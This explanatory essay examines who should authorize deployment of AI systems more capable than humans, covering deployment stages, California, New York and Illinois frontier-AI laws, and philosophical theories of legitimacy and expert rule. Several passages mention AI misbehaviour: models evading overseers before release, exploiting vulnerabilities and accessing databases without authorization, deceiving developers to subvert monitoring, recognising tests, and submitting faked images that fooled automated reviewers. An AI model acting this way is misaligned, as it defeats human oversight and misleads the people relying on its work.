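# Who should authorize the deployment of AI systems more capable than humans

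## What a deployment decision is and who makes it today

A deployment decision determines whether an AI system may go into use. Today the company that trained the system usually makes this decision alone. Critics of that arrangement would give the decision about systems more capable than humans to a national regulator, an international authority or a representative group of citizens.

Deployment means putting a system to use in any way, including inside the company that built it. Authorization means a decision that is required before deployment may lawfully or properly go ahead. In public debate, people often confuse authorization with weaker requirements, such as a duty to publish test results. Legislation often defines deployment too narrowly to cover the earliest use of a system.

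### How capable the systems of late 2026 are

A system more capable than humans outperforms skilled people across most cognitive work. Chess programs have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but hardly anyone thought they needed a license, because they can only play chess. A general system can also work in software, biology or finance, so it may affect people who never use it, and examiners can infer little about its performance in one field from a good result in another.

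The strongest public models of late 2026 fall somewhere between the two. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by the American developer Anthropic on November 9, 2026, reports that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing before release. They also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory, in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

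Ordinary paid work has proved harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to audio production. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each AI result with a professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

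By that measure, the best public system still fails at more than half of the jobs, so it is not yet more capable than humans across most work. But the best success rate rose from one job in forty to about two in five in thirteen months. Part of the gain in July came from the software around the models, in which a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, while the other models had $50. This complicates approval, because a model that an examiner passes in spring may do much more by autumn with better software and a larger budget.

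### The stages of deployment

Deployment usually begins inside the company. Anthropic says its new models helped its engineers complete software migrations before release that would otherwise have been infeasible. At this stage the company can switch the system off within minutes. It cannot so easily undo what the system has already done: the code that engineers have accepted, the research that has gone into the next model, or a copy of the weights that has left the building. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model.)

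Developers often give selected partners access next. Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. One set of weights can be at two stages of deployment at once, so a permission would have to specify the safeguards and the users as well as the model. The developer knows who its partners are and can close their accounts, but the partners keep what they have already learned, such as a list of unpatched software flaws.

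A developer that gives the public access to a system through its own servers can still withdraw the system or tighten its safeguards for everyone. Withdrawal gets harder, though, as businesses build on the system and its outputs spread.

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over it. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A later order can bind the publisher, and perhaps the larger sites that host copies, but it cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

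Requiring a permit at the point of release may be a good way to prevent misuse by outsiders, since they cannot misuse a system they cannot reach. But it comes too late if the danger lies in the system's own conduct. A model that can evade its overseers could do harm before release, because inside the company it may already have access to the code base, the computing power and the training of its successor, possibly for months before anyone applies for a permit. The strength of this argument depends on whether such conduct is a real prospect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists among documented concerns that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. It also names AI that fully automates AI research as a challenge California will have to prepare for.

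Requiring the permit earlier is also difficult because nobody can judge a model without running it. A rule could allow testing and require permission for working use. But when a developer tests a model by giving it real engineering work, testing gradually becomes working use, and an outside body would have to decide at what point permission is required.

### What counts as permission

Testing produces evidence about a system, notification informs an authority that the system exists, and advice recommends a course of action. A developer can go through all three and still release the system against everyone's wishes. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues that audits, benchmark scores and model cards (the documents that developers publish with their models) describe a system but do not settle whether it may operate in a given place for a given purpose.

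Saparning's own remedy is a certificate. A system would receive five scores, for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, and the rule would be

Authorize = approved if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, and denied otherwise,

where τ stands for the thresholds that a jurisdiction sets for a field of use. Taking the minimum means that excellent marks on four counts cannot make up for a failure on the fifth. The formula is clear about how to decide and leaves open who decides, because everything turns on τ. Whoever sets the thresholds has decided how much risk the public will bear.

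If an agency has only the power to recall an AI system, the developer can deploy it and keep it running unless the agency acts, whereas an authorization requirement prevents deployment until the agency approves. Recall also works fairly well while the system runs only on the company's servers, but hardly at all once its weights are published.

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) defines final authority as the right to authorize, delay or deny an AI system's high-impact actions. In most cases, it would give this authority to the organization that uses the system and bears the consequences, such as a hospital or a bank. This is reasonable for decisions about a particular loan or prescription, but it does not settle who should decide whether to release the system in the first place, because one hospital's refusal has no effect on what other users do. Wang also accepts that strong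 control at the developer level remains justified for the most dangerous capabilities.

### What American law requires of developers

No general statute in the United States requires a developer to get permission before deploying a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability). The developer decides by default, although the federal government intervened in some cases in 2026. The European Union and China have powers to refuse or withdraw a model. In the United States, three state laws come closest to a general regime.

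The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments. They may release the report at the same time as the model, so the law does not guarantee anyone outside the company time to read it beforehand.

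New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, finalized in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows the same plan, as does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

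| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | March 27, 2026 (final version) | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
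| Filing required to operate | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to refuse a model | None | None | None |

The filing rule looks most like a license. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers development and operation, it applies well before release, which is when a permit would be needed if internal use is dangerous. But the statement covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and neither act lets the state turn a developer away because of what its model can do. A developer that fails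 to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a full year, that is less than a tenth of one percent of the smallest revenue that brings a company under the rule.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, an auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure. A company could pass with a dangerous model, provided it had followed its framework and published what it had to publish. The audits are easy to mistake for a safety check, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as safety audits of frontier models.

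Incident reports come after the event. Under all three laws, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. One other category does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

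The three laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But they still require the developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the state receives confidential summaries of the internal risks, by default every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the risk assessments public, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

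One provision of SB 53 does constrain the deployment decision itself. A large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so a published promise to hold back a model above some level of danger has legal force. But the developer writes that promise and may change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the general approach, in which companies design their own precautions and public bodies check their claims, as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules. That is a fair case for SB 53 as a first step, but under this approach the developer still decides whether to deploy.

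New York may go further. Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The RAISE Act lets the state's new AI oversight office make rules to implement the act, but the only additional requirements it mentions concern reporting and publication. Even a mandatory kill switch would govern how a system runs, and the developer would still choose when to run it.

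### The four candidates and three practical tests

The developer knows the system best and already makes the decision. A national regulator would examine the evidence and could refuse to allow deployment, as drug agencies do with medicines. An international authority would decide for all the countries a system might harm. A representative group of citizens, chosen by lottery, would hear evidence, deliberate and decide for the public.

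Whatever right each of them has to decide, each also needs competence, which is the ability to reach sound decisions on the evidence, including about which risks are acceptable. New York's oversight office, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), got its first full-time hire in September 2026. By mid-November it had opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. An understaffed office cannot simply leave the examining to AI. Automated reviewers overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold when the Center for AI Safety tried them on the Remote Labor Index, 新智元 reports. On one design task, the model had submitted faked images, and only someone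 who opened the 3D file and inspected the geometry could tell.

Speed matters in deployment decisions because the systems being examined keep changing. The top published score on the index more than doubled between July and November 2026, while Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, almost eighteen months after the governor signed the law. But a fast decision is of little use if the body makes it before understanding the evidence.

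Capture means that a deciding or advising body comes to serve the companies it oversees, or one political faction, instead of the public. It is hard to recognize from outside. The Daily Herald reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, but they could have done so because it was sensible or because it was mild. The supply of experts is a harder problem to fix. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the developers' incident reports.

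## What gives a body the right to decide

People who argue over who should authorize an AI system more capable than humans are arguing about who has the right to decide, meaning whose decision others should respect even when they think it is mistaken. This right is different from power, which is the ability to bring something about. A developer has the power to release a model because it holds the weights, and a government has the power to stop the release because it has courts and police.

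### Power, authority and acceptance

De facto authority lies between power and legitimacy, which is the right to rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey its commands because many of them, or at least its officials, believe it has the right to command. That belief may be wrong, so a military junta can have de facto authority for decades without any right to rule.

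The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate if the people living under it have faith in it, whether because it is old, because they revere its leader or because they trust its laws. A pollster could measure that faith, so "accepted" is a clearer word for such a regime. The political theorist David Beetham objected that belief alone does not make power legitimate, because the power must be justifiable in terms of what people believe. If the public accepts a developer's releases because it wrongly assumes that a federal agency had to approve them, the public's own beliefs do not justify the developer's power. The public might also stop accepting the releases if it learned that no approval was required.

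Acceptance still matters in practice, since a body whose refusals nobody respects cannot keep a system out of use.

Philosophers distinguish between the liberty to issue and enforce orders, the power to create duties by issuing them, and a claim to obedience, and a right to decide can include some or all of these. A regulator that refuses a permit needs at least the power to create duties. The developer must then hold back even if it thinks the refusal is wrong, because the duty depends on who decided rather than on the merits of the decision. A developer that releases a model commands nobody, but it expects everyone else to bear the risk and not interfere, and that expectation also needs a justification.

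A body does not have to be perfect to have the right to decide. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that the standard for legitimacy must be lower than the standard for justice. People disagree about justice, and if each person supported only institutions that met their own ideal, no institution would get enough support to work.

### Four test cases

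Philosophers and political scientists have proposed several standards of legitimacy. Four hypothetical bodies illustrate how these standards differ. Each body claims the final say on whether to deploy an AI system more capable than humans.

- A developer has released ten frontier models without a serious accident. Nobody outside the company gave it the task of deciding for others.
- An elected government grants and refuses permits by criteria that it keeps secret, even from applicants.
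- A treaty body decides for the whole world, but its founders admit only half the world's states.
- An assembly of 200 people, whom the organizers drew by lot to mirror the population, studies the evidence for months and then votes. No parliament, treaty or referendum gave it any power.

### Consent

John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without their own consent. By this standard, a body has authority only over people who have agreed to it. Locke also denied that consent could empower a ruler to enslave people or deliberately impoverish them. The developer fails the consent standard for almost everyone, since only its customers accepted its terms of service. The assembly fails it too. The treaty body has authority over its members at most, and the elected government's authority depends on whether living or voting in a country counts as consent.

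Hardly any real government passes this test, because few people ever agreed to one. Locke answered that people tacitly consent to a country's rule by staying there and enjoying its protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons counts behavior as tacit consent only if everyone understands it as consent and knows how and when to give it, consenting is not difficult, and the consequences of dissent are not too severe. Residence rarely meets those conditions. David Hume compared a resident to a man whom others have carried aboard a ship, and who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. Defenders of tacit consent reply that a promise can bind even when the alternative is terrible, as when a soldier agrees to lay down his arms if the enemy will spare him.

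That reply may help states, but it does little for a developer. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer adapted an example of Simmons's about a board meeting. When the chairman proposes a date and nobody objects, the silence counts as agreement. It would not if a window washer swung in and made the same proposal, because he has no standing to ask. A developer that announces a launch also lacks that standing, so hearing few complaints does not mean people have agreed.

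A strict consent standard also leaves nobody with the authority to permit or forbid a highly capable system. The system's risks may reach everyone, and no body has everyone's agreement to accept those risks on their behalf. A ban requires authority over the developer, and the developer has not agreed to that either.

Some philosophers, following Immanuel Kant, ask what people would have agreed to under ideal conditions. Simmons replies that such hypothetical agreement may show that an institution is worth having, but doesn't give it authority over people who never accepted it. Consent is more useful for comparing bodies. A regulator created by an elected legislature has some link to the public's agreement, however weak, while a company that appointed itself has none.

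### Doing better by following

On the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception, a body has authority over people if they would act more in line with the reasons they already have by treating its directives as binding than by deciding for themselves what to do. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out two further conditions. The body must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh those reasons, and acting rightly on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself, which Raz called the independence condition. A valid directive then replaces the reasons behind it, so people do not weigh them again.

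A hospital with no experts of its own would usually choose a diagnostic model better by following a competent examiner than by guessing, so the examiner has authority over the hospital on that point. But this kind of authority depends on who is being directed and on what subject, so the examiner would not have it over a laboratory that understands the model better. This is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate developers, who often know their models best. Raz's remarks on coordination can help justify regulating them, because he counted the ability to secure coordination as a major ground of political authority, perhaps the main one. A developer may understand its model and still be a poor judge of when all developers should hold back. It may also know that commercial pressure biases its judgment.

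The developer with ten clean releases does well by this standard, but ten releases are too few to show that the risk is low. If every release carried the same independent chance of a serious accident, ten clean releases would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance as high as about one in four per release. The next model is also likely to be more capable than any of the ten, so their record may be a poor guide to its risk.

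The government with secret criteria is a harder case. In 2006 Raz wrote that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. The government would fail this requirement, however good its decisions, unless outsiders could check its record in some other way. Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work conflict with the requirement, because they suggest that a government may act on true beliefs about what is good even when citizens do not share them, and argues that Raz has to choose between the two positions.

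The treaty body could have authority even over people in the excluded states, provided they would do better by following it. The assembly could not, at least for now, because Raz treated legitimate authority as a special case of effective authority, and nobody acts on the assembly's decisions. Like a doctor's diagnosis, those decisions can give people reason to believe something without requiring them to obey.

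Stephen Darwall objects that good guidance does not amount to authority. A client may earn more by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow a directive even if whoever issued it has no right to demand compliance. Thomas Christiano offers a harder case, in which George, an opponent of the Nazis, runs a chemical weapons factory for them because he will do it worse than anyone else they could appoint. By following their orders he slows production, so Raz's test appears to give the Nazis authority over him. Nathan Adams would repair the test by also requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognize the responsibility that comes with directing others.

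Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, raises a different, democratic objection, that the soundness of outcomes cannot fully explain the authority of democratic decisions. Raz can partly answer this with the independence condition, because people may ought to choose for themselves which risks their society runs, even if experts would choose better. Defenders of the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, would insist that people should make this choice themselves, while defenders of guardianship, or rule by a qualified minority that knows best, would disagree.

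### Preferences, results and procedure

Political scientists distinguish public control from good results as sources of legitimacy. Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, calls them input legitimacy, which a decision gains from the collective preferences of the governed, and output legitimacy, which it gains by serving their common interests. His *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) links input to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and output to government "for the people". In a nation state the two usually reinforce each other, because the government depends on the people it governs.

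The developer has output legitimacy, which comes from good results, but lacks input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in the decision. The elected government has input legitimacy, although voters cannot punish a policy they cannot see. The treaty body has input legitimacy only from its members, and it has output legitimacy for everyone only if it also serves the interests of outsiders. The assembly may express what the public would think after months of study, but the wider public has taken no part in it, and it has no results to show.

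Opinion about the European Union suggests how vulnerable a body is when its legitimacy depends on results. Average trust in the EU fell from 57 to 33 percent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, during the financial and euro crises. These figures measure acceptance rather than the right to rule, but an AI authority with only a good record behind it could expect a similar fall after its first disaster. Legitimacy based on results, called output legitimacy, also comes only after a decision has been made, which is too late if the decision was to publish a model's weights, because they can't be recalled. A body's past results are at least some evidence about its next decision, but somebody still has to decide which results count as good.

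Input legitimacy is harder to establish when people want different things. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes two responses: seek the widest possible agreement among those affected, or let the majority decide. Seeking wide agreement lets a few people block a decision, while majority rule lets most people take a gain and leave the risk to the rest. Christiano and other democratic theorists reply that a fair vote gives the losers a reason to comply, because anyone who defies it claims more say than everyone else. The vote loses that authority where a majority denies some people basic equality. David Estlund points out that a coin toss is also fair, and the democratic theorists answer that only a vote takes account of what people think.

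Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" to input and output, meaning the quality of what happens between the two. The journal version analyzes it in terms of efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. The government with secret criteria fails on throughput. The assembly could do very well, and so could the developer if it chose to.

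This is also the weakness of throughput as a standard, because a body can give itself excellent procedures. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) discusses the Oversight Board, a court-like panel that Meta set up to issue reasoned opinions on the moderation of posts. Such a panel can improve how a company uses its power over public speech, but it does not explain why the company should have that power. Abiri is writing about acceptance, but the point also holds for the right to decide. Throughput was never meant to stand alone, however. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that good procedure cannot make up for poor input or output, while bad procedure can damage both. If so, the developer cannot earn a mandate by publishing better reports, and the elected government can lose its mandate through bad procedure.

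### A standard for bodies that no electorate chose

Elections cannot settle whether a body that acts across borders is legitimate, because there is no world electorate. Buchanan and Keohane wrote a three-part standard for such bodies, including the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the United Nations Security Council.

The body should have the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. It should also meet three substantive criteria. Minimal moral acceptability means it does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. Comparative benefit means no feasible alternative would do significantly better and could be adopted without unreasonable expense or disruption. Institutional integrity means its conduct roughly matches its declared procedures and goals. The body should also give outsiders the information they need to judge whether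 it meets these standards, and let them contest and revise its goals and whom it answers to.

Keohane later adapted the standard to places without a strong government or a democratic public, so it is reasonable to test a company or an assembly against it. Neither has the consent of democratic states. The company might meet the comparative benefit criterion if every available regulator were worse, but outsiders have no way to revise its goals.

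The number of states that join the treaty body is weak evidence of its legitimacy. A tyranny has no legitimacy to pass on, and a small democracy may join only because staying out would do it too much harm, as Buchanan and Keohane say of the WTO. So it matters which half of the world the founders left out. If they turned away democracies that wanted to join, the presumption is against the body's legitimacy. If they turned away dictatorships, the body should still give the people living there a way to be heard, because they bear the risk too. The founders might argue from comparative benefit that a universal body would never agree on anything. This is a serious argument, but it fails if the body could admit more states and still reach decisions.

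Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it. The elected government does badly by this standard, though the presumption can be rebutted. A licensing body has good reason to hide its exact test questions, since developers could train a model to pass them, and to hide findings that would help someone build a weapon. Neither reason justifies hiding the criteria themselves, such as how large a risk of mass death the government will tolerate.

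The standard sets no threshold for passing. A body's claim grows stronger the more of the substantive criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them, so two honest people could apply the whole standard to the treaty body and reach opposite verdicts. Buchanan and Keohane would accept this. People are still unsure what global institutions owe to whom, and a standard that provides for its own revision suits that uncertainty better than a fixed threshold would.

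A more practical worry is that much depends on outside groups that gather and interpret information, and nobody elected them either. Buchanan and Keohane reply that many such groups each have part of the information, so officials can never be sure what will come out and behave better as a result. This probably works less well for AI than for human rights or the environment, because outsiders can visit a polluted river but can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

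### Where the standards disagree

| Standard | Developer with a perfect record | Elected government with secret criteria | Treaty body of half the world's states | Assembly nobody empowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | Only if voting or residence counts as consent | Over members at most | No |
| Service conception (Raz) | Yes, for people who do better by relying on it | No, if people must be able to know that it is legitimate | Case by case, even over outsiders | Not while nobody follows it |
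| Input (Scharpf) | No | Yes | From members only | Weak |
| Output (Scharpf) | Yes, so far | Hard to judge | Only if it also serves outsiders | No results yet |
| Throughput (Schmidt) | Possible | No | Depends on its procedures | Yes |
| Buchanan and Keohane | No | Presumed not | Depends on who is left out and why | No |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the developer should decide. Someone who cares only about results should let it decide for as long as its record stays good, while someone who requires a mandate should take the decision away even if the replacement is somewhat worse. How much worse is tolerable depends partly on whether mistakes are reversible. While a developer can still withdraw a model, a good record deserves considerable weight. When the decision is to publish weights or deploy a system that might escape control, even one error may be unacceptable, and a clean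 record is weak evidence about a kind of failure that has never happened. The case for requiring a mandate, reasons and review in advance is strongest for these decisions.

The assembly's lack of authority is easier to fix than the developer's. A legislature could pass a law giving the assembly a mandate, and the assembly's good procedures would then support its right to decide. A legislature could also delegate the decision to the developer by statute, but the developer's managers would still answer to shareholders.

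### Five questions for every candidate

No single standard is a strong enough basis for choosing among the four candidates, but the standards suggest a few features that anyone can look for in each candidate.

1. Who gave the body its mandate, and did they have the right to give it? An election, a statute or a treaty among democracies counts. Expertise and ownership do not count by themselves, nor does selection by lot. A mandate weakens as the chain of delegation between the public and the decision gets longer.
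2. Does the body publish its criteria and give reasons for each decision? Outsiders should be able to tell whether the reasons match the criteria. If the body withholds something, it should say what kind of information it is withholding and why.
3. Can people appeal to someone who did not make the decision? The appeal should be open to those who would bear the risk of an approval as well as to a developer whose application has failed. Abiri would also have appeals correct the rules, and not just the outcome of one case.
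4. Who can remove the people who decide? Removal is a real threat only if those who hold the power know what standard the deciders should meet and whether they have met it. It also matters whose power it is: Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries.
5. What results has the body produced, compared with the best feasible alternative? The count should include useful systems that it wrongly held back as well as harmful ones that it let through. A new body has no record, so the evidence has to come from similar bodies in other fields.

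## Whether experts or the people affected should decide

Some people think those who understand highly capable AI best should have the final say over it, while others think everyone it affects should. Both views are much older than AI, and political theorists debated them at length when discussing nuclear weapons.

### The argument for guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word "guardianship" for rule by those who know best. Plato gave the classic defense of it in the *Republic*. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture taken from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl also found the idea in Confucius and in Lenin's theory of the vanguard party. Under guardianship, experts would decide whether to deploy AI systems more capable than humans.

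1. A good decision about deploying such a system requires rare knowledge.
2. A small minority has that knowledge.
3. Those who know best should decide.
4. So that minority should decide.

Dahl thought nuclear weapons policy was probably the strongest case for guardianship, because the decisions were so complex and so many lives depended on them. AI may now be as strong a case, since few people can tell whether a model behaved well in a test because it is safe or because it recognized the test.

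According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), some democrats reply to arguments of this kind that political questions have no correct answers, and others reply that knowledge of the answers is spread evenly among citizens. Neither reply works well here, because the question of whether a model will help an amateur make a pathogen has a correct answer, and most citizens don't know it.

### Risk as a moral question

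Dahl replied that decisions about weapons require more than knowledge of weapons. Someone also has to judge whether it is permissible to threaten a war that nobody could justify fighting, which targets are acceptable, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Generals and physicists have no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspected that their work might even dull their moral sense.

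Dahl gave the example of a choice between two nuclear strategies. The first has a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills virtually everyone in the United States. The second makes war much more likely, but that war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl said that no expert answer to this choice could exist, and he was right even if the experts know the exact probabilities. Someone who wants the fewest expected deaths should choose the first strategy as long as war is less than a quarter as likely under it as under the second, while someone who wants above all to avoid losing the whole population should choose the second, however likely it makes war.

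Deployment decisions have the same structure. Evaluators may be able to estimate the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether a one in 10,000 chance is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is about military AI, warns of processes that turn risk assessors into decision-makers by removing the ways public values could influence the decision.

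Dahl also doubted experts' judgment within their own fields. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a flu outbreak that would kill 600 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain program, but when the experimenters described the same options in different words, most chose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl also cited practical failures, such as the American air defense warning center that still had no reliable emergency power supply in 1982.

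These examples show that experts make mistakes, but the public might make more. The moral point is stronger, though a defender of guardianship can answer that the guardians should be both wise and well informed. Dahl replied that no discipline teaches people to be both. He suggested asking anyone who claimed such all-round wisdom to set out policies in a dozen fields, and letting specialists in each field examine them.

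Dahl argued against rule by guardians, not all expert influence. Guardians would hold power permanently, and the people could take it back only by revolution. His argument therefore does not rule out a technical regulator whose powers a legislature can withdraw.

### What makes an expert the boss

In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), the philosopher David Estlund argues that even if a group had both the technical and the moral knowledge, its members couldn't conclude that they should rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would be entitled to govern everyone else if Catholicism were true. And if they were powerful enough, nobody else would have to be convinced that it was.

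Estlund thinks that expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views can accept the claim to expertise. They may reasonably worry that a well-educated group has a hidden bias that outweighs its knowledge, and Estlund does not require them to prove it. A panel of AI researchers would face this objection, since people who have spent their careers building AI may be too eager to see it used. In a follow-up, *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund says that a boss's authority can be justified, but not by "because I know best". In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff does not doubt that experts know more, but he also denies that this gives them authority.

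The best answer from defenders of expert rule comes from the philosopher Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), which starts from a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant anyway. The verdict has no authority, even if the defendant is guilty, because the jurors were negligent with someone else's life. Brennan generalizes this into a competence principle, that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or significantly alter their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or unreasonably. Voters' decisions also have these effects, so he would let only competent citizens vote.

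This avoids Estlund's objection, because Brennan claims that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He accepts that a voting exam would be unjust by Estlund's standard, since reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark, but he considers universal suffrage the greater injustice.

Brennan's competence principle is a strong argument against settling an AI deployment by a referendum in which most voters have never looked at the evidence. It is equally strong against leaving the decision to a developer that skips its own tests to beat a rival. But the principle is only that some people should not have power, which Brennan himself distinguished, in a comment at Econlib (2011), from a principle that some people should. His model of a competent body is the jury, made up of ordinary people whom a court picks at random and requires to hear the evidence.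 The competence principle therefore requires whoever decides to study the case carefully, but they don't have to be specialists.

Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy as well as expert rule, because reasonable people object to every political arrangement. Estlund can answer that majority rule at least does not rank citizens as fit and unfit to govern. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that every reasonable person must accept being outvoted.

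Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that we don't have to choose between democracy and expert rule, because a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of rule by the knowledgeable. They also argue that objections to expert rule based on hidden bias and reasonable disagreement do not apply to this form. If they are right, experts can hold power over AI, provided voters or their representatives gave it to them.

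### A say for everyone affected

The rival argument starts from the consequences of the decision.

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Deploying a system more capable than humans could affect everyone on Earth.
3. So everyone on Earth should have a say.

The first premise, the all-affected principle, goes back to a Roman law maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulfur into the upper atmosphere with a giant gun. Some countries get better weather and others get worse storms, but only Americans have any legal way to stop him. A developer that releases a powerful AI system is in much the same position. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* similarly concludes that no single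 state can control nuclear weapons democratically, because most of the people the weapons could kill have no vote there.

A narrower rule would give a say only to people whom a decision legally binds. *Who Should Decide?* names this rule and the broader one, which includes everyone affected, as the leading principles in the debate over democratic boundaries. The narrower rule is a poor one for risks that cross borders. An American permit for an AI system would bind the developer but nobody in Indonesia, so Indonesians would have no say, however much the system changed their lives.

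The philosopher Robert Goodin pushed the all-affected principle furthest in a 2007 article, which *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains and criticizes. Goodin noticed that who is affected often depends on what is decided. For example, a government that permits an AI system affects the victims of its misuse, while a government that refuses affects the patients the system would have helped. Since the voters must be chosen before the outcome is known, they must include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. Any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so Goodin concluded that the principle supports giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world."

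He admitted that this was impractical and proposed getting as close to it as possible. Lagerspetz objects that nobody knows what counts as close. If the whole world can't vote on a question, it doesn't follow that a nation should decide it rather than a town. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that theorists also disagree about whether an effect has to be actual, probable or merely possible. These difficulties are serious for zoning or school policy, but they matter less for an AI system that could transform every economy or escape control, because it would probably affect nearly everyone under any of these definitions.

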